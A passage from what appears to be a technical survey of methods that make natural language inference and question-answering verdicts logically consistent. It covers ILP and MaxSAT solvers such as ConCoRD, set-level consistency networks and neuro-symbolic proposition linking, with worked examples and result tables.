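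V(model) · (1 − e^(−μ)) − μ · V(gold)

With μ = 1.6, this is about 0.048. With a strict rule, μ is infinite, so the correct answer gets a probability of zero in the 2% of cases where it breaks the rule. A strict solver therefore makes at least one error in each of those cases.

The condition also explains why a solver can help less when the model has been trained with a penalty for breaking the rule. That training lowers V(model), and if the rule is imperfect and the penalty strong enough, V(model) can fall to V(gold) or below. In that case, no penalty for violations in the solver's objective improves the result.

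### Linking answer choices about one passage

Pujari and Goldwasser (2020), in *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension*, used ILP where the relations are predictions. They worked with MultiRC, a reading test in which each question has about five answer choices and several can be true. One system judged whether each choice is true, given the passage. An NLI model then predicted how the choices relate to each other, and a solver applied two rules:

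- If a choice is true and entails another choice, the other is true.
- If a choice is true and contradicts another choice, the other is false.

The objective used the confidence of both systems. The NLI model was first trained only on SNLI. Pujari and Goldwasser then trained it further on pairs of MultiRC choices. They kept a predicted entailment as a training example if both choices were true, and a predicted contradiction if the first choice was true and the second false.

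The test set has 953 questions. A question counts as fully correct only if the system judges every choice correctly.

| Method | All choices correct | At most one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments | 18.15% | 52.99% |
| Solver, NLI model trained on SNLI | 19.41% | 56.13% |
| Solver, NLI model also trained on MultiRC | 21.62% | 55.72% |
| Joint model, trained on both tasks | 20.36% | 57.08% |
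| People | 56.56% | 83.84% |

The number of questions answered fully correctly rose from 173 to 185 with the SNLI-trained NLI model and to 206 with the further training. These gains were on ordinary test questions, not selected for their conflicts, though the system stayed far below human performance.

The gain is surprising because the predicted relations were often wrong. The SNLI-trained model identified 55.1% of them correctly on development data, and further training raised this to 66.3%. For entailment, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 57.3%. Pujari and Goldwasser report that the model often predicted entailment when two choices shared many words, and contradiction when one contained "not".

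The paper acknowledges that the labels behind these percentages are rough, because two true answers need not entail each other and a true answer need not contradict a false one. An NLI model trained on these labels learns which answers tend to be true or false together, so part of the improvement may come from this pattern rather than from logic.

Some links also depend on the passage. If a woman in the passage says she snacks when she shops, "She went shopping this extended weekend" makes "She ate a lot of junk food recently" more likely. Neither sentence entails the other, so an NLI model given only the two choices lacks the information to connect them.

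The paper also tested SemEval-2018 Task 11, in which each question has two choices and exactly one is true. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.1%, but this result comes from the joint model, not from adding a solver to finished scores. It is also only about 0.2 points above the original question-answering system's published result of 81.94%.

### Solvers for language models' verdicts

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models. It gives a model several linked questions about one case, with entailment, contradiction and unknown as the possible answers. A program translates the answers into logic, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together and repairs them if they can't. The measure of consistency across whole sets of answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions stayed about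 the same.

Translation into logic was correct in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the subject. When translation failed, the system usually answered "unknown". This avoids a confident wrong answer, but it is another form of retreat to neutral and can raise consistency without answering more questions correctly.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) addresses conflicts that appear only among three or more claims. For example, any two of the claims "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carla" and "Carla is older than Anna" can be true together, but all three can't. The method asks a language model whether groups of claims are consistent and tries to keep the largest consistent group. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the model always judges consistency correctly. The paper acknowledges that real judgments are noisy and can change with the prompt.

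Results on the order of events are better. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) has a language model label which events in a text come before others, without training it for the task, and then enforces transitivity, so if A comes before B and B before C, A must come before C. Enforcing this constraint removed every inconsistency, and accuracy improved when the method also used self-consistency prompting. Transitivity suits time order better than entailment between loosely worded sentences, because "before" is transitive whenever the labels refer to the same events and points in time.

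## Repairing sets of answers with an NLI model and a solver: ConCoRD

A strict solver must satisfy every rule in its input, so a false rule can force an error. ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection) instead assigns a penalty for breaking each rule. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to repair the answers of question-answering models. Unlike in the clinical trial systems, the NLI model here supplies the constraints, and the solver repairs another model's answers.

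### How ConCoRD works

A base model proposes one or more answers to each question and assigns each answer a probability. A small language model turns each question-answer pair into a sentence, since NLI models are trained on sentences. The NLI model takes these sentences in pairs and predicts the most likely relation between them, with a confidence. A solver then picks the set of answers that best fits both the base model's probabilities and the predicted relations.

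In one example from the paper, the base model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The NLI model classifies the two resulting sentences as contradictory. The solver then changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, which was also among the base model's candidates.

The solver works on a weighted MaxSAT problem, which consists of logical clauses. Hard clauses must hold, such as the condition that each question gets exactly one answer. Soft clauses can be broken at a cost, and the solver looks for the lowest total. For a yes/no question, let p be the probability of the base model's answer, and let c be the NLI model's confidence in a relation. The costs are

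changing the answer: β · ln(p / (1 − p))

breaking the relation: (1 − β) · (−ln(1 − c))

The setting β lies between 0 and 1 and balances the two models. At 1 the solver keeps all the base model's answers, and at 0 it uses only the relations. ConCoRD also discards any relation with a confidence below a second setting, λ.

### Three statements about sparrows

Suppose a base model has answered three questions about sparrows, and the NLI model has found two relations between the statements. The second relation is wrong, since birds are animals. With β at one half, both kinds of penalty shrink by the same factor, so the table omits that factor.

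| Answer or relation | Confidence | Cost of changing or breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| "A sparrow is a bird": yes | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| "A sparrow has feet": no | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| "A sparrow is an animal": yes | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| "Bird" entails "has feet" | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| "Bird" contradicts "animal" | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The original answers break both relations, which costs 3.22. These are the main options:

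| Bird | Feet | Animal | What the solver changes or breaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Breaks both relations | 3.22 |
| No | No | Yes | Changes "bird" | 2.20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Changes "feet" and "animal" | 1.79 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Changes "feet", breaks the contradiction | 1.32 |

The last row has the lowest total penalty of the eight combinations, and all its answers are correct. The solver flips the doubtful answer about feet because the entailment is strong, and it violates the false contradiction constraint because that relation is weak.

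The outcome depends on the NLI model's confidence. If its confidence in the false contradiction were 0.8, the penalty for breaking that relation would be 1.61, more than the 1.39 for changing "animal". The solver would then return the answers that a sparrow is a bird and has feet but is not an animal.

### Gains in three settings

Mitchell and colleagues first tested ConCoRD on closed-book questions, which a model answers without a reference text. The questions, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, came from BeliefBank, a collection of 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The base models were two sizes of Macaw, a question-answering model.

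The second test used groups of related questions about 725 images, such as what color a horse is and whether it is brown. The solver chose between the two most likely answers to each question.

The third test used the Natural Questions dataset. The NLI model compared each of four answers with a sentence from a relevant passage, and the solver chose among the answers, treating the sentence as true. For example, a sentence about Melbourne's role after the 1901 federation changed the answer for Australia's first capital from Canberra to Melbourne.

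The scores are accuracy for images and F1 for the other two settings. For passages, F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The last column gives the score from always choosing the best candidate.

| Setting and base model | Alone | With ConCoRD | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, Macaw-Large | 83.1 | 91.4 | – |
| Closed-book, Macaw-3B | 85.5 | 93.1 | – |
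| Images, LXMERT | 65.6 | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| Images, ViLT | 78.4 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Passage, T5-Small | 20.7 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Passage, T5-Large | 31.4 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| Passage, T5-3B | 33.2 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

Consistency on the closed-book questions rose too, from 83.5% to 92.0% for Macaw-Large and from 87.1% to 94.7% for Macaw-3B. Consistency here is one minus Li and colleagues' conditional violation rate, measured on hand-collected rules. BeliefBank suits the method because it has about 150 facts per entity, so the solver can usually use many related answers to correct a wrong one.

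The passage results are less impressive than they look, because F1 rose by less than two points even though ConCoRD had a sentence with information about the answer and the base model had to answer from memory.

In all three settings, about seven in ten of the solver's changes were improvements. It made 723 good and 277 bad changes to Macaw-3B's answers, 576 good and 238 bad to LXMERT's, and 168 good and 69 bad to T5-3B's. For Macaw-3B, the net gain of 446 answers is only about 3.5% of the 12,636 facts. F1 rose by 7.6 points, but it measures performance on the "yes" answers, and most of the correct answers are "no".

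The solver took less than 4 milliseconds per question on average for closed-book questions, less than 1 for images and less than 20 for passages. One batch of closed-book questions and one of image questions could not be solved quickly, so the researchers set time limits of 30 and 10 seconds. Finding the relations takes much longer, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. For the 1,072 facts used to tune the closed-book settings, computing the answers and relations took up to two hours with the largest NLI models.

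### Which relations helped

Mitchell and colleagues also ran the solver with only one type of relation. Macaw-Large reached an F1 of 89.2 with contradictions alone but only 82.7 with entailments alone, slightly worse than without any repair. Macaw-3B did better with entailments alone (91.7) than with contradictions alone (86.5). Both models scored highest when the solver used both types. On passages, the choice of relations made almost no difference.

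Entailments need special treatment when one statement has many consequences. Suppose "A sparrow is a bird" entails ten other statements, each with a confidence of 0.9, and the base model rejects two of them. Accepting the first statement then violates two relations, for a penalty of 4.6 if β is again left out. Rejecting it violates none, because a false statement can have true or false consequences, so the eight consequences that the base model accepts don't count in its favor.

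The paper's "entailment correction" adds half the penalty for a broken relation whenever an entailment holds but its two statements aren't both true. The penalty for rejecting "bird" is now 11.5, while the penalty for keeping it is still 4.6. If all the confidences are equal, the relations favor a statement whenever the base model accepts more than half of its consequences. This is a majority vote, whereas in strict logic a single false consequence refutes a statement. But a vote makes sense when some of the rejected consequences, or the relations themselves, may be mistakes.

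The correction helped in five of six combinations of base model and NLI model. It raised Macaw-3B's F1 from 88.6 to 93.1, but with one of the NLI models it lowered ViLT's accuracy from 81.0% to 80.4%.

### When the NLI model is wrong

Suppose the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction between two correct answers. With β at one half, the solver keeps both only if the less certain answer has a probability above

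1 / (2 − c)

The limit is 0.71 for a contradiction with a confidence of 0.6, and 0.95 for one with a confidence of 0.95. In the second case, the base model's confidence in its answer must be about as high as the NLI model's confidence in its mistaken prediction.

Better settings can prevent some of this damage. For Macaw-Large, tuning gave a β of about 0.75 and a threshold λ of about 0.86. In the sparrow example with the false contradiction at 0.8, this β alone makes the penalty 1.04 for changing "animal" and only 0.40 for breaking the contradiction, so the solver keeps the correct answer. It still corrects the answer about feet. The threshold would remove the false contradiction, because 0.8 is below 0.86. But a false contradiction with a confidence of 0.99 would pass the threshold, and breaking it would carry a penalty of 1.15, so the solver would change "animal".

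The best settings varied widely. The tuned values of β were 0.21 and 0.40 for images and about 0.1 for passages, where the solver relied mostly on the NLI model. ConCoRD therefore needs labeled examples for tuning, even though it trains neither the base model nor the NLI model. For images, the researchers tuned it on 123,746 questions. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of the threshold λ. The researchers could find a good β for almost any λ, but some values of β didn't work well with any λ.

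The best NLI model also depended on the task. Mitchell and colleagues compared three, and the one that did best on passages did worst on the other two tasks. On the closed-book questions, Macaw-3B's F1 ranged from 89.2 to 93.1 depending on which NLI model supplied the relations.

Surprisingly, the NLI model's relations worked better than the hand-collected rules. ConCoRD reached an F1 of 91.4 for Macaw-Large and 93.1 for Macaw-3B, compared with 86.2 and 90.5 when the solver used the rules instead. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may be better than strictly following a fixed list. The NLI model may also have found useful relations that the list lacked.

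Some errors start with the base model. In one image example, it assigned such high confidence to a wrong answer that the solver changed a correct answer to match. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses a similar network of entailments and contradictions to check claims against retrieved texts, but calculates a probability for each claim instead of choosing one best set of answers. It gives one example claim a probability of 0.59, which shows uncertainty that a "true" label would omit.

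### More consistent but no more accurate

A language model can also generate the constraints itself. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) does this for multiple-choice questions with a system called REFLEX. REFLEX prompts the model for statements that would together entail each answer, then repeats the process for those statements. It also prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and each inference step is valid, and adds the negation of every statement. A MaxSAT solver then removes the conflicts with the lowest total penalty.

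For example, the model answered that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders. It also answered that mammals give live birth and that giraffes are mammals. After the repair, the system chose giraffes.

On three datasets, the share of applicable rules that the model's beliefs satisfied rose from 86–88% to 96–97%. Accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.5 and 1.0 points on two datasets and falling by 0.2 on the third. One likely reason is that each question involved more than 350 statements on average, and only a few of them were possible answers. Most repairs could therefore improve consistency without affecting accuracy.

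The rules linking statements to their negations contributed most. Without them, consistency on one dataset fell from 96.1% to 90.4%.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them an important rule was missing, and in about another 30% the solver failed to correct a false belief. Bad rules contributed to only about 10% of the errors. One such rule was that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and spiders are animals.

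### Applying ConCoRD to verdicts on one premise

Mitchell and colleagues did not use ConCoRD to repair an NLI model's own verdicts, so we can only infer how well it would work for that purpose. The base model would be a classifier that judges each hypothesis against the premise, with entailment, neutral and contradiction as the candidate answers. A second NLI model would compare the hypotheses with each other, without the premise.

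The constraints would need a small change because a contradiction in ConCoRD means only that two statements are not both true. This would still allow an entailment verdict on one hypothesis and a neutral verdict on the other. For mutually exclusive hypotheses, the soft clauses should be "if the premise entails H1, it contradicts H2" and the same with H1 and H2 swapped.

On the clinical trial data, this method would probably gain less than THiFLY did, because it would not change pairs in which both statements were rejected and should not change compatible pairs such as the two tumor-stage statements. But it would not depend on every pair having exactly one true statement.

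The closest evidence is Pujari and Goldwasser's solver, which improved answers about a passage even though many of the relations from its NLI model were wrong. In the NLI setting, a single model might produce both the verdicts and the relations meant to correct them. If that model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, the same mistake could affect both.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

ConCoRD compares statements only in pairs, so it misses conflicts like the one among the three claims about the ages of Anna, Ben and Carla. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give another example:

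- A: The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
- B: The train does not arrive at 8.
- C: The train does not arrive at 9.

Any two of these can be true together (B and C if the train arrives at 10), but all three cannot. An NLI model that judged every pair correctly would find no contradiction, so ConCoRD would have nothing to repair.

Song and colleagues' network, SC-Energy, reads all the statements at once as one text. It is based on the smaller RoBERTa model and returns a single number, called the energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. Training compares a consistent set S_C with an inconsistent set S_I and uses the loss

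L = max(0, E(S_C) − E(S_I) + α)

The loss is zero once the inconsistent set's energy exceeds the consistent set's by at least the margin α. If α is 1, the consistent set's energy is 0.2, and the inconsistent set's is 0.9, the loss is 0.3. The network also learns from combined sets. For example, two inconsistent sets joined together should have a higher energy than one alone. A threshold chosen on separate data then divides consistent from inconsistent sets.

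Song and colleagues built two datasets. Set-SNLI combines SNLI sentences with "not", "or" and "if", so some conflicts involve three or more statements. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about images, without the images. Every inconsistent set in it includes two answers that conflict directly. For testing, they also joined up to four sets into larger ones.

The table compares judging each set as a whole with judging every pair within it and calling the set inconsistent if any pair conflicts. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. Always answering "inconsistent" would score 0.416. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, reasoned step by step. The trained models learned from the same dataset they were tested on.

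| Model | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.577 | 0.985 | 0.490 | 0.973 |
| Energy network | 0.697 | 0.987 | 0.563 | 0.981 |

Judging whole sets worked better than checking pairs in every case, but conflicts that appear only when three statements are taken together are just part of the reason. Set-LConVQA has no such conflicts, and pairwise checks did worse there too. False alarms are a likely cause because they add up over many checks, as they can with the 57 chatbot rules, and a set of 14 statements has 91 pairs. Consistent with this, the trained pairwise models did best when Song and colleagues let a set pass with roughly 20% to 40% of its pairs flagged as conflicting.

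GPT-4o also mislabeled consistent sets as inconsistent when given a whole set at once. On Set-SNLI, it correctly labeled only 29% of the large consistent sets made from four smaller ones, compared with 92% for o3-mini and about 96% for SC-Energy.

The ordinary classifier did almost as well as the energy network at this task, but the energy network was better at finding the faulty statements. To find them, a program tries removing each statement in turn, deletes the one whose removal lowers the energy most, and repeats until the set passes. This identified exactly the right statements in 92.3% of cases on Set-LConVQA, compared with 78.4% for the classifier and 73.4% for GPT-4o.

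These high scores depend on training data that resemble the test data. After training only on Set-LConVQA, SC-Energy scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, hardly better than always answering "inconsistent". Adding 200 Set-SNLI examples to the training data raised the score to 0.727. SC-Energy also did much worse on GPT-4o's answers to related cause-and-effect questions. It detected 54.8% of the inconsistent sets, while GPT-4o detected 39.2% when checking its own answers.

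### Solver-based repair of newer language models

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* uses a language model without special training to find small groups of conflicting claims within an inconsistent set. It then deletes a few claims, including at least one from each group. On sets of about 28 claims, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the valid claims when asked directly for the largest consistent subset, and 96.8% with this method. On a second dataset, asking directly kept slightly more, 98.4% compared with 95.8%. The first dataset contains only conflicts between two claims, so the large gain there does not show that the method can handle three-way conflicts.

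In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, the language model revises the answers that the solver finds in conflict, and tries to change the latest one before withdrawing earlier ones. With this repair, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, only slightly above the 84% it reached with step-by-step reasoning and no solver. But repair left 94% of the answer sets free of conflict, compared with 60% for step-by-step reasoning. Replacing a conflicting answer with "unknown" left 88% of the sets free of conflict, with an accuracy of 82%.

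Strict logic can turn a translation error into a wrong verdict. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a theorem prover changed 378 labels, and 52 of the changes were wrong. In 41 of these, the premises contradicted each other after translation into logic, which made every hypothesis provable. The prover tried each hypothesis before its negation, so it labeled all 41 true. Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory premises and were right only by luck. If the prover left labels unchanged in such cases, 96.4% of its remaining changes on one dataset would be correct, but overall accuracy there would fall by 1.5 points. Soft clauses avoid this failure because a MaxSAT solver can violate the ones with the lowest total weight and still use the rest.

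Repair works best when most of the original answers are right. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on simple relations among 11 to 51 objects, and none was completely consistent. Its two repair methods, one graph-based and one energy-based, could recover the correct relations when errors were sparse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) made language models' forecasts more consistent without lowering their accuracy, but people had to specify how the events were related. The paper suggests training a separate model to identify these relations, as the NLI model does in ConCoRD.

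## Deriving the verdict by logic from links between propositions

ConCoRD and the ILP systems correct verdicts after a network has produced them. Other systems use the network only to judge small pieces of the two sentences, and derive the verdict from those judgments by logic. Verdicts derived from the same pieces by the same logic might agree without correction.

*NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021), an early example, treats inference as a search for a path of edits from the premise to the hypothesis. From "A motorcyclist with a red helmet is riding a blue motorcycle down the road", the program can delete "with a red helmet" and "blue", since the shorter sentence must also be true, and then change "down the road" to "along a roadway". Rules about word meaning and sentence structure decide which deletions and replacements are safe. After "all", a narrower word is safe, so "All animals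 eat food" can become "All dogs eat food". A neural network judges whether two phrases are paraphrases. If the program finds no path and no sign of contradiction, it answers neutral.

NeuralLog reached 90.3% accuracy on SICK. Accuracy fell to 71.4% without the neural paraphrase step and to 74.7% without the rules for deletion and replacement. But its verdicts on related hypotheses can conflict. If H1 entails H2, any path of edits from the premise to H1 can continue to H2, but the program explores only the edits that look closest to the hypothesis it is testing. It may therefore find a path to H1 and miss the one to H2.

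### From two sentences to one verdict

*Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) replaces the search with explicit links between propositions. A parser turns each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who does what to whom. A fixed program then converts the graph into short propositions combined using words such as "and" and "not".

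One of the paper's examples has the premise "A police person is on a motorcycle on the side of a street" and the hypothesis "A person is on a bike". In slightly smoother English, the propositions are:

- s1: the side is part of a street
- s2: the person has a police role
- s3: the person is located at a motorcycle
- s4: the person is located at the side
- t1: the person bikes

The premise becomes s1 ∧ s2 ∧ s3 ∧ s4 and the hypothesis becomes t1. If t1 has the same wording as a premise proposition, the program treats the two as equivalent. Otherwise, a small neural network called the linker compares t1 with every premise proposition. It can choose one entailment link (s → t1), one contradiction link (¬(s ∧ t1)) or no link. With four premise propositions, there are nine choices.

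For each pair, the linker produces scores z_E, z_C and z_N for entailment, contradiction and neutral. The choices compete on these values:

entailment link: z_E − z_N

contradiction link: z_C − z_N

no link: 0

Suppose the three scores for s3 and t1 are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The entailment link gets 1.5 and the contradiction link −0.2. If no other premise proposition has a link that scores above 1.5, the system chooses s3 → t1, as it did in the paper. For a longer hypothesis, the most probable set of links combines the best choice for each proposition.

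A SAT solver, which checks whether a set of logical clauses can all be true, then finds the verdict. It first tests whether the premise and the links can be true while the hypothesis is false. Here they can't, because s3 and s3 → t1 imply t1, so the verdict is entailment. Otherwise, the solver would check whether the premise, the links and the hypothesis can all be true. The verdict would be neutral if they can and contradiction if they can't.

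The gold label for this pair is contradiction, probably because the annotators took "bike" to mean a bicycle. The parser also turned being on a bike into the activity of biking. The system got the label wrong, but a reader can see which link produced the verdict.

The clauses also avoid two errors in an earlier design. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give similar propositions the same symbol and contradictory ones opposite symbols. In their examples, "tiger walk" and "tiger move" share a symbol, so moving would also entail walking. "Tiger sleep" becomes the negation of "tiger walk", so a tiger that isn't walking would have to be asleep. The clause s → t avoids the first error because it works in only one direction, and ¬(s ∧ t) avoids the second because it makes the propositions mutually exclusive but allows both to be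 false.

### Learning links that nobody labeled

The training data contain gold labels for sentence pairs but not for links. At the start of each pass through the data, the program takes the current most probable set of links and every set that differs from it in one choice. The solver computes the verdict that each set produces, and training favors sets that produce the gold label. If no set does, the example does not affect the linker's training in that pass.

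Before training, 58% to 75% of the examples had at least one such set, depending on the dataset. For the versions Feng and Bikakis selected, the share was 89% to 97%.

However, a correct label doesn't guarantee correct links. In the motorcycle example, a contradiction link from any of the four premise propositions would produce the gold label. The linker could produce that label by wrongly marking a police role as incompatible with biking.

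To evaluate the links, the researchers collected 3,600 pairs of propositions, which GPT-6 labeled and one researcher reviewed. On pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, the linker recognized 97% to 99% of the entailments but only 29% to 45% of the neutral pairs, and it wrongly linked the rest. On SICK, it recognized fewer than 5% of the contradictory pairs, although the full system found 71% of the contradictions between sentences. Explicit negation partly explains the difference. If a premise proposition entails t and the hypothesis is "not t", the contradiction follows by logic without a contradiction link.

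### Better links, but lower accuracy than an ordinary classifier

Feng and Bikakis compared their system with three others. The first is an ordinary classifier that uses the same small network of 33 million parameters and reads both sentences whole. The second applies that classifier to pairs of propositions without further training, then runs the SAT solver. The third is Feng and Hunter's system with its fixed linking method. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three training runs for the neural systems.

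| Dataset | Whole sentences | Classifier used as linker | Fixed linking | Trained linker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.2% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 78.2% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 79.1% | 39.4% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 80.3% | 39.1% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| SICK | 87.1% | 72.8% | 82.1% | 84.2% |

Training the linker clearly helped. On SNLI, the classifier used as a linker found 95% of the contradictions but only 9% of the neutral pairs, so it labeled almost every pair a contradiction. The trained linker's 11-point gain over this classifier on SICK is less certain, because one poor run lowered the comparison system's average. In the other two runs, the gain was 5 to 6 points.

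The ordinary classifier was still more accurate on every dataset, by about 18 points on MultiNLI. Training the linker on 60,000 examples instead of 30,000 added only 0.6 to 1.4 points on SNLI and MultiNLI. Much of the difficulty is in translation, which the linker can't change. Of 2,000 errors the system made, 66% involved propositions or formulas that lost or distorted meaning. On MultiNLI, the share was 87% to 89%.

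In one MultiNLI example, a credit union has nine percent interest in the premise and one hundred percent in the hypothesis. Both propositions become "percentage entity interest", which omits the figures, so the program treats them as equivalent and predicts entailment.

Feng and Bikakis report no measure of agreement between verdicts on different hypotheses. They also trained a separate linker for each of the three datasets and did not test any linker on a dataset other than its own.

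### Which verdicts must agree

Given the same premise, a proposition gets the same link in every hypothesis that contains it in the same wording. The parser translates the premise without using the hypothesis, and the linker scores each pair of propositions from their wording alone.

Deriving the verdict by logic guarantees some consistency between related hypotheses. In *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026), which uses a similar translation method, "A cute dog chases a cat" and "No cute dog chases a cat" contain the same two propositions, and the second sentence's formula is the negation of the first's. Any links that make one sentence entailed therefore make the other contradicted, and if one is neutral, so is the other. A sentence also always entails itself, provided that the translation succeeds and the premise is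 consistent.

Some translation methods lack even this guarantee. In *Prove What You Can*, a language model proposes a proof and a theorem prover checks it step by step. The system translates each step separately, so the same premise can get a different formula in different steps. Translating separately helped accuracy, since one bad translation no longer ruins the whole proof. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, accuracy averaged 88.4% over five models, compared with 83.1% for the best competing method.

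In Feng and Bikakis's system, the guarantee holds only when the wording and the translation are the same. Four of the system's published errors show how conflicts can arise otherwise. In the table, the second verdict is the system's actual error, and the first follows from the rule for identical wording, assuming the parser translates the repeated words the same way.

| Premise | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Source of the conflict |
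|---|---|---|---|
| A man is speaking | A man is speaking: entailment | A man is silent: entailment | Wrong link |
| A deer is jumping over a fence | A deer is jumping over a fence: entailment | A deer is jumping a fence: neutral | Different propositions for the same meaning |
| The credit union has nine percent interest | It has nine percent interest: entailment | It has one hundred percent interest: entailment | Lost number |
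| The man is not exercising | The man is exercising: contradiction | A man is doing pull-ups: neutral | No suitable link available |

In the credit union example, the translation makes different statements identical, so the system must give them the same verdict. Models made the same error on the near-identical clinical trial statements, but here the logic guarantees the error.

The pull-ups example is more troubling because the linker made no mistake. Doing pull-ups entails exercising, so a premise that rules out exercising must also rule out pull-ups. But links run only from premise propositions to hypothesis propositions. Under the premise, s, "the man exercises", is false, so both s → t and ¬(s ∧ t) are true whether the hypothesis proposition t is true or false. No available link can produce the correct verdict, so training could not remove this conflict.

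The same restriction can break the symmetry rule for contradiction. If "A man is doing pull-ups" is the premise, the linker can connect pull-ups to exercising, and the solver can find the contradiction with the hypothesis "The man is not exercising". If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, the solver can't find the contradiction.

### What shared links would require

To solve the problem, the system would need links between the hypotheses' own propositions as well as links to the premise. Each unmatched proposition has at most one link, which leads back to the premise, so combining the premise links for several hypotheses into one set of clauses normally changes no verdict.

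In the pull-ups example, a link from "the man does pull-ups" to "the man exercises" would let the solver change the neutral verdict to contradiction, because the premise rules out exercising and therefore pull-ups. A link from the hypothesis back to the premise would have the same effect without a second hypothesis.

Feng and Hunter (2024) provide a precedent for a shared vocabulary in *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation*, defining a translation that gives matching propositions the same symbol across a whole set of formulas. The program would also have to respect transitivity for entailment links. *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (2022) trains links between predicates with penalties that encourage transitivity.

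When hypotheses are linked to each other, the best link for each proposition may conflict with the others. If the system records that speaking entails silence and also that the two hypotheses exclude each other, its clauses contradict the premise. A strict solver would then derive every proposition. The system would have to choose all the links together or let the solver break some for a penalty, as ConCoRD does.

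Suppose the wrong entailment link scores 1.2, a contradiction link scores 0.9, and a link that makes the two hypotheses mutually exclusive scores 2.0. Keeping the entailment link means dropping the link between the hypotheses, for a total of 1.2. Replacing it with the contradiction link lets the link between the hypotheses stay, which raises the total to 2.9 and corrects the verdict on "A man is silent".

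But the existing linker would not reliably supply that extra link. The first hypothesis contains the same proposition as the premise, "man speak", so comparing it with "man is silent" in the same order would produce the same wrong entailment. Correcting the error would require comparing the two in reverse order or using another model.

False links would become a larger problem as the number of hypotheses grows. With 17 hypotheses of four propositions each, there are 4,352 ordered pairs of propositions from different hypotheses, and most would probably be neutral. A linker that recognizes fewer than half of the neutral pairs would add many false rules. Sentence labels are of limited use for training a better linker. If a premise entails two hypotheses, they can't exclude each other, but no combination of verdicts on one premise proves that two hypotheses exclude each other.

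*Pairwise Logical Selection* comes closest to judging hypotheses together. In two tasks, its system chooses between two claims given the same source text. It builds the links for each claim separately, averages a score over many possible sets of links, and picks the claim with the better score. It chose correctly in 63.7% and 54.4% of cases, while an NLI model that read the whole texts reached 72.5% and 70.6%. Feng and Bikakis leave link choices that depend on one another to future work.
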